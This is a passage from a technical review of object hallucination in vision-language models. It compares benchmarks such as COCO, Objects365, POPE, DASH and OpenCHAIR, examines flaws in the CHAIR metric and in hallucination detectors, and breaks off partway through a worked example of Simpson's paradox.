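| Model | COCO, all mentions | COCO, per category | Objects365, all mentions | Objects365, per category |
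|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 18.3% | 20.1% | 47.0% | 50.1% |
| LLaVA-1.3 | 19.5% | 20.1% | 42.4% | 47.4% |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 21.0% | 22.4% | 45.5% | 48.7% |
| InstructBLIP | 29.2% | 22.8% | 45.5% | 46.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 31.9% | 30.1% | 46.0% | 46.1% |
| LLaMA-Adapter V2 | 36.4% | 31.8% | 53.3% | 51.1% |
| mPLUG-Owl | 44.5% | 33.7% | 56.3% | 51.8% |

Across all eleven models, the average share of wrong mentions rose from about 30% on COCO to 50% on Objects365, so absolute rates measured on one dataset do not apply to the other. The differences between models also shrank. For example, MiniGPT-4 made far fewer errors than InstructBLIP on COCO but slightly more on Objects365.

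The longer list is only one possible cause of the rise. Scoring now includes correctly described lamps as well as invented ones, so adding a category raises the rate only if models get it wrong more often than the other categories. The photographs are also less familiar to the models, and the labels may be less complete. Scoring the Objects365 photographs with only COCO's eighty categories would help separate the effect of the list from that of the images.

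Model rankings carry over from COCO to Objects365 better than hallucination rates do. Kaul and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.90 after excluding one model as an outlier. That model was probably LLaVA-1.5, which ranks ninth on COCO but second on Objects365 by their main metric. With all eleven models included, the correlation calculated from the published scores is about 0.70. This still supports using COCO for rough comparisons between models, but an individual model's rank can change considerably between datasets.

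Changing the type of test affected the rankings more than changing the dataset did. On COCO, the rank correlation between *THRONE* and POPE was only 0.2, so a model that answers yes-or-no questions well may still invent many objects in a description.

*Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which mainly compares detection methods, also reports that models tend to hallucinate more on Objects365 than on COCO.

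### What the averages suggest about frequency

Kaul and colleagues do not break their results down by category, but comparing the pooled and per-category averages gives a rough indication of whether models are especially error-prone on common objects. The pooled average depends mostly on the categories a model mentions often. If it is higher than the per-category average, the model's mentions of those categories are wrong more often than its mentions of others.

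A program that ignored the image and named categories at their COCO frequency would be wrong in about 45% of its mentions of people but about 95% of its mentions of benches, because people are in more photographs. Its pooled figure would therefore be lower than its per-category figure. On COCO, at least five of the eleven models had a pooled figure higher than their per-category figure. mPLUG-Owl had the largest gap, at 10.8 points, and also had the largest share of errors in COCO's ten most frequent categories in the 2023 study by Li and colleagues. These models seem to mention some common objects more often than the images justify, beyond what the base rate would produce.

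On Objects365, only three of the eleven models had a higher pooled figure. The gap for mPLUG-Owl fell to 4.5 points, and InstructBLIP's 6.4-point gap disappeared. The tilt towards common objects may therefore be weaker when the list is longer and the photographs are not from COCO. But the evidence is indirect, because the categories a model mentions most are not necessarily the most frequent ones in the images. Averages over 365 categories also include many that a model rarely mentions, and a few errors can greatly change the result for such a category. Settling the question would require error counts for each category.

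### Asking about every COCO category

Kaul and colleagues also extended POPE without changing the list of categories. POPE asks about at most twelve of COCO's eighty categories for each image. Their version, POPE-C, asks about all eighty for each of COCO's 5,000 validation images. The share of yes answers that were correct fell from 81.9% to 58.7% for LLaVA-1.5 and from 58.0% to 7.7% for LLaVA-1.3. Kaul and colleagues conclude that POPE severely underestimates hallucination.

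That is true of the number of errors per image, but a question about a typical absent object is much easier than POPE's negative questions. Assuming about three labelled categories per image, LLaVA-1.5's scores imply that it wrongly answered yes for about 2% of the absent categories in POPE-C, compared with 20% in POPE. Precision falls because absent categories outnumber present ones by about 25 to 1, so even a low error rate produces many wrong yes answers.

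Two thirds of POPE's negative questions are about objects selected for frequency or co-occurrence, so the tenfold difference shows how heavily errors concentrate on those objects. They may also be harder to recognise or more often left unlabelled when present, and the two versions use different sets of photographs. Still, LLaVA-1.5 almost never says that the average absent COCO object is present.

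### Photographs that lack the usual companions

In *VALOR-EVAL*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2024) came closer to testing co-occurrence without a fixed list. They used images from GQA, whose object labels are much more detailed than COCO's, although many of its photographs probably come from COCO's collection. They identified objects that are strongly associated with certain others, then looked for images where such an object appeared with something unusual and without the things it usually appears with. For example, they might choose a photograph of a bed with a bicycle beside it but no pillow. A model that relies on co-occurrence should be prone to mentioning a pillow anyway.

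Two annotators checked the images, and people listed all the objects in the foreground and background. GPT-4 then extracted the objects from each model's description and matched them with this list, allowing for synonyms. Any object could count as a hallucination, whether or not COCO has a category for it. When Qiu and colleagues compared GPT-4's scores with human scores for InstructBLIP, the correlation for hallucinated objects was 0.91.

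For three models, they compared 50 of the selected images with 50 picked at random from GQA. They did not compare common combinations directly with uncommon ones. The share of objects that did not match anything in the image rose from 23.5% to 25.5% for InstructBLIP, from 15.5% to 27.9% for LLaVA-1.5 and from 35.9% to 38.4% for GPT-4V. All three increases are consistent with an effect of co-occurrence, but only LLaVA-1.5's is large. With 50 images in each group, the other two could easily be chance.

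The selected images also contained 1.69 more objects on average, so they may have been harder to describe for reasons unrelated to unusual combinations. The method does not fully separate co-occurrence from frequency. Qiu and colleagues chose the objects that usually appear with the main object by raw counts and by how often each appears when the main object is present. An object that is common everywhere scores highly on both measures. Selecting images without such objects creates more opportunities to hallucinate common things, much as POPE's popular questions do.

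The most useful result would be the share of hallucinated objects that were the missing companions. Adding a pillow to the bed would support the theory, but adding a lamp to every photograph would not. Qiu and colleagues report only overall rates, so LLaVA-1.5's 12.4-point increase is suggestive but does not establish the cause.

### Several objects at once

*Multi-Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* introduced a different test, ROPE (Recognition-based Object Probing Evaluation). Red boxes mark five objects in a photograph, and the model must pick a name for each from a list of fifty classes. The list is shorter than COCO's, but the photographs come from ADE20K, a dataset of labelled scenes, as well as COCO. ADE20K supplies slightly more than half the images in the randomly mixed set.

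Every box contains a real object, so an error means giving that object the wrong name. These errors include more than the object hallucinations that CHAIR or POPE measures, because the wrong name might fit something else in the photograph. The table gives the share of correct names on images outside the datasets' training splits.

| Model and type of question | Five of the same class | Random mix | Five different classes |
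|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-13B, five at once | 63.1% | 27.6% | 8.4% |
| LLaVA-13B, one at a time | 71.9% | 42.7% | 23.4% |
| GPT-4o, five at once | 80.3% | 63.3% | 54.5% |
| GPT-4o, one at a time | 79.8% | 63.5% | 53.7% |

The researchers conclude that mixed classes cause more errors, but accuracy fell almost as steeply when the models named one object at a time. GPT-4o showed no real difference between the two types of question. Each column uses different photographs, so most of the drop may come from the objects and scenes rather than the mix of classes in the question. A photograph with five apples may be easier than one with five different kitchen tools.

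A second test kept the photographs the same and gave clearer evidence of a shortcut. The first four boxes marked objects of one class and the fifth marked something else, such as four apples followed by an orange. The prompt gave the correct names for the first four. LLaVA's accuracy on the fifth object fell to almost zero, from 23.35% when it was asked about the same objects individually, and nearly all its errors repeated the earlier name. The repeated answers in the prompt created a strong bias toward that name independently of COCO's class frequencies, which fits the view that models tend to follow whatever pattern is available.

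ROPE also helps to explain why studies seem to disagree about frequency. The researchers used COCO's class counts as a proxy for training frequency and compared the true and predicted classes in LLaVA-13B's errors. The model was less likely to misname objects from frequent classes, but its wrong answers tended to be frequent classes. If it calls a whisk a fork, an analysis by true class counts an error on a rare object, while an analysis by predicted class counts a hallucination of a common one.

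However, a program that guessed names according to their frequency would also produce both patterns. It would often guess common classes correctly by chance, and most of its wrong guesses would be common classes too. The paper charts the distributions but does not compare them with such a program, so it is unclear how much, if at all, the model favours common classes beyond what their frequency would produce. The model also favoured names near the start of the list of options, so the format of a test can create bias too.

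### Rare objects and other kinds of data

Some evidence that hallucination is linked to object frequency comes from models that work with 3D scenes instead of photographs. *Understanding and Evaluating Hallucinations in 3D Visual Language Models* (2025) plots each object's hallucination rate alongside the share of scenes that contain it. The two curves are close for both models compared, 3D-LLM and LL3DA. The pattern is therefore not confined to COCO photographs, but the base rate could again account for much of it.

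Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *DASH*, looked for errors on a much wider range of objects. They used COCO's 80 categories and 100 each from Objects365, ImageNet and Open Images, for a total of 380. The Open Images categories range from that dataset's most common objects to its least common, some of which have no labelled examples.

Augustin and colleagues searched ReLAION-5B, a huge collection of web images, instead of using a fixed set of photographs. For each object, they used a language model to write fifty descriptions of scenes that did not contain the object but might lead a vision-language model to report it. They retrieved matching photographs and kept those in which an object detector did not find the object but the vision-language model reported it. They then retrieved similar photographs to check that the error was systematic. A second version of the method generated images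 to mislead the vision-language model and used these for the search.

For PaliGemma and two versions of LLaVA-NeXT, the searches found more than 19,000 groups of similar images, containing about 950,000 images. PaliGemma reported fireboats in photographs of water cannons, and ptarmigans (a type of grouse) on mountainsides where there were none. Sheet music led to false reports of cellos. Many of the images also misled other models, including Qwen2-VL-72B.

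None of these objects has a COCO category, and models are unlikely to have learned from COCO that ptarmigans live on mountains. The results therefore suggest that models generally tend to expect objects that suit the scene. They do not show how common such errors are, because the method searches for failures. It also partly selects for this kind of error, since the language model was instructed to describe misleading associations. The second search method found many errors with no obvious connection to the scene, such as cartoon frogs and dragons that a model mistook for a dam.

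A study can use a longer category list and still control co-occurrence carefully, but few do both. *Stranger Things* (2026), which tests models on synthetic images of objects without their typical neighbours, uses only COCO's eighty categories to keep the study manageable. Researchers could use its method with a longer list, such as that of Objects365, but the paper leaves rarer and more specific categories to future work.

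## Hallucinated objects outside any fixed list

Even a list of several hundred categories leaves out most of the things a model can name. *Mitigating Open-Vocabulary Caption Hallucinations* (Ben-Kish, Yanuka et al., 2023) gives the example of a picture of a child playing the drums, which a model captions "A man playing the guitar". The man and the guitar are both wrong, but CHAIR counts no hallucinations. It treats "man" and "child" as synonyms for COCO's "person" category, and it ignores the guitar, an out-of-vocabulary hallucination, because COCO has no category for guitars.

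Suppose the caption had continued "next to a chair and an amplifier", and the picture showed neither. CHAIR would count the man as correct and the chair as hallucinated, and leave out the guitar and the amplifier. It would report one hallucination in two object mentions, while a person comparing the caption with the picture would find all four objects wrong.

### What a closed list can rank

If a researcher scored thousands of captions this way, chairs might well come first among the hallucinated objects. That would show that the model hallucinates chairs more often than other objects on COCO's list, such as toasters or kites. The model might still hallucinate guitars, curtains or trees more often, but CHAIR never counts those.

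Percentages have the same limitation. In the 2023 study by Li and colleagues, 48.5% of LLaVA's hallucinated objects came from COCO's ten most frequent categories, but the total counted only objects in COCO's eighty categories. If LLaVA had also invented an equal number of unlisted objects, the share would have been about 24%. Some of those unlisted objects, such as shirts and windows, may also be more common in the photographs than bowls or benches, which would change the ten most frequent categories too.

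Comparison with ALOHa, a metric from Petryk and colleagues, gives some idea of how many hallucinated objects CHAIR misses. ALOHa uses a language model to extract objects from a caption, then compares them by meaning with objects from reference captions and an object detector. It correctly identified 13.6% more hallucinated objects than CHAIR in a set of annotated COCO captions, and 30.8% more on nocaps, where many objects are outside COCO's categories. ALOHa can also miss hallucinations, so these figures do not cover every one that CHAIR misses.

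CHAIR can also report hallucinations that are not in the captions. Wang and Lai (2026) checked the 440 hallucinations that CHAIR's script reported in Qwen3-VL-8B's captions of 500 COCO images and classed 127 of them as miscounts in *CLOSE*. The script often counted the colour orange as the fruit. It also reduced "seated" to "seat" and counted it as a chair, which accounted for 22 of the miscounts. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, only 9 of 431 reported hallucinations were miscounts. A newer model can therefore seem to hallucinate chairs because it describes people as seated.

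### How OpenCHAIR works without a list

Ben-Kish and colleagues built OpenCHAIR, a benchmark of about 5,000 generated images, to measure hallucination of any kind of object. They gave the language model Llama-2 some COCO captions as examples and had it write new ones in a similar style but with more varied objects, particularly ones outside COCO's categories. They used a parser to find the nouns, kept those that refer to concrete things, and balanced the captions across types of object. The image generator Stable Diffusion XL then made a picture for each caption. The researchers checked the image-caption pairs by hand and removed about 3%.

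OpenCHAIR covers about 2,400 types of object, including corkscrews, wheelchairs and pine cones. Just over half of these appear at most three times, and 22% appear only once. The benchmark can be used to estimate how often a model hallucinates overall, but it has too few examples of rare types, such as corkscrews, to show how well a model handles each one.

To score a model's caption, Ben-Kish and colleagues extract the objects it mentions. They then give a language model the text from which the image was generated, but not the image, and ask whether an image matching that text would contain each object. The score is the share of objects that get a "no", which count as hallucinations. *AdaIAT* (2026), which uses 2,000 of the images to test a method for reducing hallucination, describes a version that also lets the language model answer "uncertain" and leaves those objects out of the score.

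The table compares two captioners, each in its original form and with two methods for reducing hallucination. TLC-A targets the objects on CHAIR's list. MOCHa, by Ben-Kish and colleagues, uses no list and trains the captioner to give enough detail without contradicting the human captions.

| Captioner | CHAIR_i, COCO images | OpenCHAIR score, generated images |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP-Large | 2.3% | 19.2% |
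| BLIP-Large with TLC-A | 1.9% | 19.2% |
| BLIP-Large with MOCHa | 2.1% | 18.3% |
| BLIP-2 | 1.7% | 17.0% |
| BLIP-2 with TLC-A | 1.3% | 17.0% |
| BLIP-2 with MOCHa | 1.4% | 16.6% |

TLC-A scores better than MOCHa on CHAIR for both captioners, but it makes no difference on OpenCHAIR, where MOCHa brings a small improvement. A developer who relied on CHAIR would therefore choose TLC-A, which reduces only hallucinations of objects on CHAIR's fixed list.

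OpenCHAIR's scores are about eight to thirteen times as high as CHAIR's, but unlisted objects do not explain the whole difference. The captioning models were trained on COCO's captions, and OpenCHAIR's generated pictures and their contents were less like that training data. OpenCHAIR is also stricter about names. If a model calls a goose a duck, CHAIR accepts it because both are birds, while OpenCHAIR can count the duck as a hallucination.

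### Errors from generated images and a model judge

A short caption does not mention everything in the picture generated from it. If the caption is "a bowl of soup on a table", the image generator might add a spoon. A captioner that correctly mentions the spoon could then get a "no" from the judge, which is given only the original caption. Ben-Kish and colleagues acknowledge that correct objects can be missing from the captions. This probably happens most with objects that usually go together, because image generators also learn which objects appear together in photographs. These omissions could therefore make models seem to hallucinate such objects more often than they do.

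The judge can also make the opposite mistake and accept an object that isn't in the picture. If the original caption describes a family eating dinner, a language model may infer that there are chairs and accept any that the captioner invents. Allowing the answer "uncertain" reduces this problem, but leaves the uncertain objects out of the score. If a captioner mentions ten objects and the judge labels six real, two hallucinated and two uncertain, the score is 2 out of 8, or 25%. The true rate could be anywhere from 20% to 40%, depending on whether the two uncertain objects are real. A captioner that relies on co-occurrence would be expected to invent this kind of object, one that is likely but not certain to be in the scene.

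Ben-Kish and colleagues compared OpenCHAIR's and CHAIR's decisions with human judgements for more than 400 objects. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of a metric's accuracy on real objects and on hallucinated ones. OpenCHAIR scored between 93.0% and 94.5%, depending on the captioner, and CHAIR between 77.4% and 89.9%. The human checkers used different images for each metric, so the figures are not directly comparable, but OpenCHAIR's judge seems fairly reliable.

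Even so, a small error rate matters when most objects are real. If the judge were right 94.5% of the time about both real and hallucinated objects, a measured rate of 17.0% for BLIP-2 would mean a true rate of about 12.9%. The difference between BLIP-2 and BLIP-2 with MOCHa is only 0.4 points, so it deserves little weight.

Ben-Kish and colleagues note that captioners may also perform differently on generated pictures than on photographs. One of their pictures shows a dog in a wig and glasses. *OVFact* (Wysoczańska, Buch and colleagues, 2025) takes another approach to long captions, using visual grounding (locating the named objects in the image) and other tools instead of human annotations. The check therefore uses the image itself, although the grounding tool can still miss an object that is there.

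### How DASH searches for misleading images

OpenCHAIR's makers decided what would be in each image before testing any models. DASH, by contrast, starts with an object and looks for real images that mislead a particular model about it. For each of their 380 object classes, Augustin and colleagues searched in four steps:

1. **Queries.** A language model writes the fifty misleading scene descriptions. For a fire engine, one might be a fire station with red doors.
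2. **Exploration.** For each query, the system retrieves twenty images from ReLAION-5B, the large collection of web images. It keeps an image only if an object detector gives the object a confidence of no more than 0.1 and the vision-language model answers yes when asked whether it can see the object.
3. **Exploitation.** The system retrieves fifty similar images for each one it kept, discards near-duplicates and applies the same two checks.
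4. **Clustering.** The system groups similar misleading images together.

This version, DASH-LLM, depends on a language model's guesses about which scenes will mislead. A second version, DASH-OPT, turns the descriptions into generated images and adjusts them until they mislead the model being tested. If $C$ stands for the image generator's settings and $q(C)$ for the resulting image, it minimises

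$$L(C)=-\log p_{\text{vlm}}(\text{yes}\mid q(C))-\log\left(1-p_{\text{det}}(\text{object}\mid q(C))\right)$$

The first term falls as the vision-language model becomes more confident that the object is there. The second falls as the detector becomes more confident that the object is absent, which discourages the generator from drawing it. In the search for bathtubs, one image began as scented lotions on a shelf and ended as a person shopping for bath bombs. PaliGemma also wrongly detected bathtubs in real photographs of bath bombs. The table gives the results for PaliGemma and for LLaVA-NeXT with two different language models, Vicuna and Mistral.

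| Model | DASH-LLM images | DASH-LLM clusters | DASH-OPT images | DASH-OPT clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma | 99,300 | 1,892 | 221,700 | 3,895 |
| LLaVA-NeXT, Vicuna | 162,400 | 3,632 | 252,000 | 4,632 |
| LLaVA-NeXT, Mistral | 78,500 | 2,001 | 133,800 | 3,229 |

The detector replaces human labels, so some of these errors could be the detector's. Augustin and colleagues checked ten DASH-OPT images per object for PaliGemma by hand and found that most of the apparent errors were real. The object was present in 5.2% of the images, and another 7.8% were ambiguous. The labels were less reliable for the 137 POPE questions to which PaliGemma had apparently wrongly answered yes, where the object was present in 25.5% of cases and another 22.6% were ambiguous.

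### Transfer to other models and DASH-B

Augustin and colleagues then tested whether images that misled one model also misled others. The table gives the average share of images that led each model to confirm the absent object and, for comparison, the share of visible objects that the model confirmed in ordinary photographs.

| Model tested | Absent objects confirmed | Visible objects confirmed |
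|---|---|---|
| Prismatic, CLIP encoder | 60% | 83% |
| LLaVA-NeXT, Vicuna | 56% | 87% |
| Prismatic, SigLIP encoder | 43% | 77% |
| PaliGemma | 35% | 81% |
| LLaVA-NeXT, Mistral | 31% | 83% |
| LLaVA-NeXT, Llama | 31% | 81% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 19% | 85% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 18% | 85% |
| Llama 3.2-VL-11B | 11% | 80% |

The two Prismatic models have the same language model but different image encoders, and their error rates differ by 17 points. The LLaVA-NeXT models have the same image encoder but different language models. On the DASH-LLM images found for PaliGemma, the Vicuna version confirmed 49% of the absent objects and the Llama version confirmed 26%. The image encoder and the language model therefore both seem to affect these errors. Some of the difference comes from a general tendency to answer yes, since the models that confirmed more absent objects often confirmed more visible ones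 too. Qwen2-VL is an exception, since it confirmed few absent objects but a high percentage of visible ones.

DASH-B is a smaller benchmark made from these results. Augustin and colleagues selected images that misled both Qwen2-VL-72B and Llama 3.2-VL-11B, and two people confirmed that the objects were absent. This left 1,341 images covering seventy objects. The researchers then added an equal number of images that do contain the objects.

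PaliGemma 2-3B wrongly confirmed 59.1% of the absent objects in DASH-B but only 2.7% of those in POPE. For Ovis2-8B, the rates were 55.2% and 5.1%. GPT-4o-mini had the highest accuracy on DASH-B, at 86.3%, but still wrongly confirmed nearly a quarter of the absent objects. A model can therefore have a low error rate on POPE and still make many systematic errors elsewhere. The DASH-B rates do not measure how often models make mistakes on ordinary photographs, because every absent-object image in DASH-B had already misled two capable models.

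Training can reduce these errors without improving POPE scores. After Augustin and colleagues fine-tuned PaliGemma on other images from DASH, its accuracy rose from 56.4% to 68.0% on DASH-B but fell from 87.2% to 86.4% on POPE.

### What the misleading images have in common

Some images that lead models to hallucinate an object show things that often appear with it, but many have a different connection to the object or no obvious one. Co-occurrence is therefore unlikely to be the only cause of these hallucinations.

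| Object the model confirmed | What the images showed | Likely connection |
|---|---|---|
| Fountain pen | Handwriting and stacks of paper | Things used together |
| Dogsled | Snowshoes and winter gear | Same setting |
| Hockey puck | Stacked oranges and other round things | Shape |
| Strawberry | Wreaths and door decorations | Red and green colours |
| Beehive | Portraits of women | A hairstyle with the same name |
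| Bluehead, a fish | Blue furniture | Part of the name |
| Dam | Cartoon frogs, bare feet, a park bench | None apparent |

Augustin and colleagues proposed most of these explanations after looking at the clusters they had found. They do not count how many clusters fit each explanation, and with enough imagination a person can link almost any two things. DASH-LLM's instructions also favour objects that usually appear together. DASH-OPT starts from the same descriptions but can move away from them, and it produced about 61% of the clusters, including most of the odd ones.

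Connections through names are the hardest to explain by which objects appear together in photographs. For example, PaliGemma reported ptarmigans on mountainsides where there were none. The birds do live on mountains, but Augustin and colleagues suggest that places such as Ptarmigan Peak may be responsible. If a web photograph of the peak has "Ptarmigan" in its caption, a model could learn to connect the word with mountains even though the picture contains no bird. Counting how often ptarmigans and mountains appear together in photographs would miss this connection. The researchers checked several of the images that misled PaliGemma and found that they showed mountains with unrelated names.

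Tests on COCO images can also miss errors about objects that are on COCO's category list. "Apple" is a COCO category, and PaliGemma wrongly confirmed that there were apples in photographs of colourful Wellington boots. It did not make this mistake on the most similar images that Augustin and colleagues found in COCO and Objects365. A longer category list would not have revealed the error without different photographs.

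### When a correction covers only the list

A closed list can also cause problems when researchers use it to correct a model's captions. Wang and Lai's method, CLOSE, runs a check each time a model mentions a new object on the list while writing a caption. It prompts the same model with a separate question about whether that object is in the image. LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B answered "no" for 44% to 62% of the objects they had hallucinated.

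CLOSE combines this answer with a score based on the model's internal states and ranks the mention against earlier ones. It rejects a set share of mentions, starting with the riskiest. It then deletes the text back to the rejected object, bans its listed names and lets the model continue.

Wang and Lai tested the effect on unlisted objects with Qwen3-VL-8B and 500 images from AMBER, a hallucination benchmark with its own images and object list. The figures below therefore refer to AMBER's list and images, not COCO's. CLOSE used a rejection rate of 35%. It checked only the objects on AMBER's list in one condition, and in another it also checked 21,451 nouns from WordNet, a lexical database of English.

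| Captions | Hallucinations on the list | Hallucinations off the list | Total | Real objects mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 159 | 153 | 312 | 5,750 |
| CLOSE, official list only | 0 | 210 | 210 | 4,940 |
| CLOSE, with the external vocabulary | 2 | 7 | 9 | 4,346 |

When CLOSE checked only the official list, it removed every listed hallucination, but unlisted ones rose from 153 to 210. The total fell by a third, while a score based on the list would fall to zero. Wang and Lai attribute the increase to the model renaming some of the banned objects with words that are not on the list. In those cases, the model repeats the same mistake about the image in words that the metric does not count.

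The external vocabulary reduced the total to 9, but the captions also lost 24% of the real objects they had mentioned. This loss was partly due to the 35% rejection rate. Only about 5% of the objects in the original captions were hallucinated, so CLOSE had to reject many real objects to reach its target. On 100 other AMBER images, a rejection rate of 20% reduced hallucinations from 85 to 18 and real objects by 10%.

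The counts depend on the judgments of another model, Claude Opus 5.5. Two separate runs checked every noun in the captions against the images, without being told which method had produced each caption. Wang and Lai counted a hallucination only if both runs judged the object absent. The runs agreed on 96% of the nouns for which both gave a definite answer, but two runs of one model can make the same mistakes. The runs also left 2,014 of the 9,403 items unresolved because at least one run was unsure or judged that the noun was not an object. The large differences between methods are probably real, but the exact totals are less certain.

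Among objects with agreed judgements in the original captions, 5.4% of those on AMBER's list were hallucinated, compared with 4.9% of those off it. At least for this model and these images, listed objects were not much more likely to be hallucinated. But AMBER's list does not rank objects by frequency, so this comparison cannot show whether common objects are hallucinated more than rare ones.

### Frequency beyond COCO's list

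Augustin and colleagues tested the role of frequency by dividing their Open Images classes into four groups, from most to least common. For all three models, DASH found more misleading images for rare objects than for common ones. PaliGemma had trained on yes-or-no questions about Open Images photographs, so the class counts describe part of its training data. The LLaVA-NeXT models had not, but the researchers suggest that Open Images may resemble the data used to train those models' image encoder.

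This is the opposite of the 2023 finding, but DASH counts how many misleading images a search can find, which depends on more than how readily a model makes the mistake. Web images related to chairs often contain a chair, so the detector removes them from the search. There may be many images related to a rare animal that don't contain it. The detector may also miss rare objects more often, which would let through more images that do contain them. A fairer comparison would test common and rare objects on equal numbers of images, with people checking that each object was absent.

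DASH also names the object in its question, while a model writing a caption has to choose which objects to name. A model could wrongly answer yes whenever it is asked whether an image shows a ptarmigan, yet never mention one in a caption because the word is so rare. DASH's result for yes-or-no questions therefore need not contradict the finding about captions.

The OpenCHAIR and CLOSE totals don't show whether the 2023 finding holds beyond COCO's list, because they combine common and rare objects. To test this, researchers would need to count every hallucinated object in a set of captions and compare those counts with how often each object appears in the model's training captions. They would also need a base-rate comparison. If models hallucinated windows, trees and shirts more than chairs, they might still favour frequent objects, but the prominence of furniture would come largely from COCO's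 list.

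## Studies of model internals that use COCO

To study what happens inside a model when it hallucinates objects, researchers usually have it caption COCO images and use CHAIR to label each object word as correct or hallucinated. They then compare what the model computed as it produced the two groups of words, such as attention (how much weight the model gives to each part of the image and the earlier text), hidden states (the numbers each layer passes to the next) or output scores (the probabilities of possible next words).

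COCO's skew can affect this comparison because the hallucinated and correct groups contain different objects. Dining tables were the most hallucinated category for almost all the captioners that Rohrbach and colleagues tested, so the hallucinated group is likely to contain many tables. Any difference in how a model processes the words "table" and "zebra" could then be mistaken for a difference between hallucinated and correct objects.

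Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Attention, Different Truths*, followed the usual procedure with LLaVA-1.5-7B and 500 COCO images. In layers 20 to 27 of the model's 32, where attention to the image is dominant, that attention was about equal for correct and hallucinated words. The researchers then translated the most attended parts of the image into words using the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to earlier hidden states. For a real suitcase, these parts produced fragments such as "suit" and "lug". For a hallucinated mobile phone, the most attended part was a blurry patch of ground that did not translate into "phone".

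When the researchers masked the most attended parts of the image and generated the description again, about two thirds of the hallucinated objects disappeared. They attribute those errors to unclear visual evidence, such as a round, ceramic-looking area that the model called a bowl. They attribute the hallucinations that remained, such as a microwave in a kitchen that had none, to context.

This 2:1 ratio depends on which objects the model hallucinated. If it hallucinates tables mainly because of context and bowls mainly because of blurry patches, the same model could produce a different ratio on photographs with fewer meals. A hallucination that persists after masking may still have a visual cause, because the model's attention moves to other parts of the image that could be just as unclear.

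### How a detector can succeed by recognising the word

Some researchers use these internal signals to train a detector, a classifier that predicts whether each object word is hallucinated. Suppose a model's captions mention dining tables 100 times and zebras 100 times, and a detector has learned only to tell the two words apart.

| Category | Correct mentions | Hallucinated mentions | Detector's output |
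|---|---|---|---|
| Dining table | 40 | 60 | Always "hallucinated" |
| Zebra | 98 | 2 | Always "correct" |

The detector catches 60 of the 62 hallucinations and is right about 158 of the 200 mentions, or 79%. Many studies report AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a random hallucinated mention a higher score than a random correct one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 50%, and this detector scores 84%. But it gives real and hallucinated mentions of the same category the same score, so its AUROC within either category is only 50%. It would flag all 100 tables mentioned in a set of restaurant photographs even if 95 of them were real.

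A detector can learn this rule without being given the word as an input, because hidden states contain information about the word, and attention may follow a different pattern for a large table than for a small cup. A method with no training can also be affected. If it scores each object by the probability the model assigned to the word, common words may get systematically different scores from rare ones.

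Nobody seems to have measured the size of this effect in real captions. It depends on what share of each category's mentions are wrong, but Rohrbach and colleagues ranked categories by how often models hallucinated them. The POPEv2 study claims that the bias lies in the output layer. The probes behind that claim avoid the problem because they cover only dogs.

### Testing on categories left out of training

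Researchers can check for this shortcut by training a detector on some categories and testing it on others. If a detector trained without any labelled mentions of toasters can still separate real toasters from hallucinated ones, it must have learned something more general than which words are often hallucinated.

A detector should be tested on how well it separates hallucinated from real mentions of the same category. If the test pools all the left-out categories, a detector could still score better by recognising the kind of object, for example by treating couches like chairs. Calculating AUROC separately for each category and averaging the results prevents this. It also works for methods that have no training, where leaving categories out would change nothing. A simpler check is to compare the detector with a baseline that scores every mention by its category's hallucination rate in the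 training captions.

Captioning researchers already have a split that could be adapted to test detectors. *Captioning Images with Diverse Objects* (2016) uses a version of COCO that leaves eight objects out of a captioner's training data: bottle, bus, couch, microwave, pizza, racket, suitcase and zebra. The split's makers grouped COCO's eighty categories by the similarity of their names' meanings and left out one object from each group. Leaving out whole groups would be a stricter test for a detector, because training on chairs could not then help it with couches. It would also be useful to test a detector on people and dining tables without training on them, but the split keeps both in training.

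No study of hallucination detectors appears to have run this control, but Hsu, Kirtane and Huang (2026) ran a related test in *Not Every Mention Is a Claim*. They used 25,497 mentions of COCO categories from five models' captions to compare twelve detectors, including a classifier trained on the states of a language model that never received the image. They set each detector to flag 10% of ordinary correct mentions, then tested it on phrases such as "a bench for people to sit on", which name an object without claiming that it is there.

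The text-only classifier flagged 46% to 60% of these mentions, depending on the captioning model. A classifier that used a middle layer of the captioning model flagged 51% to 63%. Much of the information the second classifier uses therefore seems to be available without the image. This information could include the phrasing and position of a mention as well as the object's name, so the result does not isolate the effect of category. Hsu and colleagues repeated their key comparisons on mentions matched for position, and the same could be done for category.

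Their results also add to the evidence that CHAIR's labels are less reliable for newer models. CHAIR counted about half of these mentions as hallucinations, even though the models never claimed the objects were present. Such mentions make up 5.0% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's object mentions, and the model hallucinated 6.6% of the objects it did claim were present. If CHAIR is wrong equally often in ordinary captions, errors of this kind would account for more than a quarter of this model's apparent hallucinations, compared with about 2% for LLaVA-1.5-7B. Phrases about what something is for often mention people, so these errors may also make some categories seem to be hallucinated more often than they are.

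### HaloProbe and Simpson's paradox

A model might attend less to the image when it hallucinates an object, so attention could help detect hallucinations. Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2026) tested this in *HaloProbe*, using LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions of 5,000 random COCO images. They averaged the attention that each object word gave to the twenty most attended parts of the image, across layers 5 to 18. Correct words had higher average attention than hallucinated ones.

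But attention to the image falls as a caption gets longer, and hallucinated objects tend to come later. When Zohrabi and colleagues compared words at the same position, the difference reversed, and hallucinated words had equal or higher attention at most positions. This is an instance of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in the combined data disappears or reverses within the groups that make it up. If $A$ is attention, $y$ is whether the word is correct and $t$ is its position, then

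$$E[A\mid y]=\sum_t p(t\mid y)\,E[A\mid y,t]$$

Correct words can have the higher overall average because $p(t\mid y)$ puts more of them at early positions, where all words get more attention.

Repetition explains most of the remaining difference in attention between correct and hallucinated words. A model attends more to the image when it first mentions an object than when it repeats it. Correct objects are often repeated, while most hallucinated objects appear only once, so at any given position a larger share of the hallucinated words are first mentions. When Zohrabi and colleagues compared only first mentions at the same position, attention to the image was about equal for correct and hallucinated words.

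The following invented numbers reproduce both steps. In this example, attention depends only on a word's position and whether it has been mentioned before. Among the correct words, 80% are early and 50% are first mentions. Among the hallucinated words, 20% are early and 75% are first mentions.

| Words compared | Attention, correct | Attention, hallucinated |
|---|---|---|
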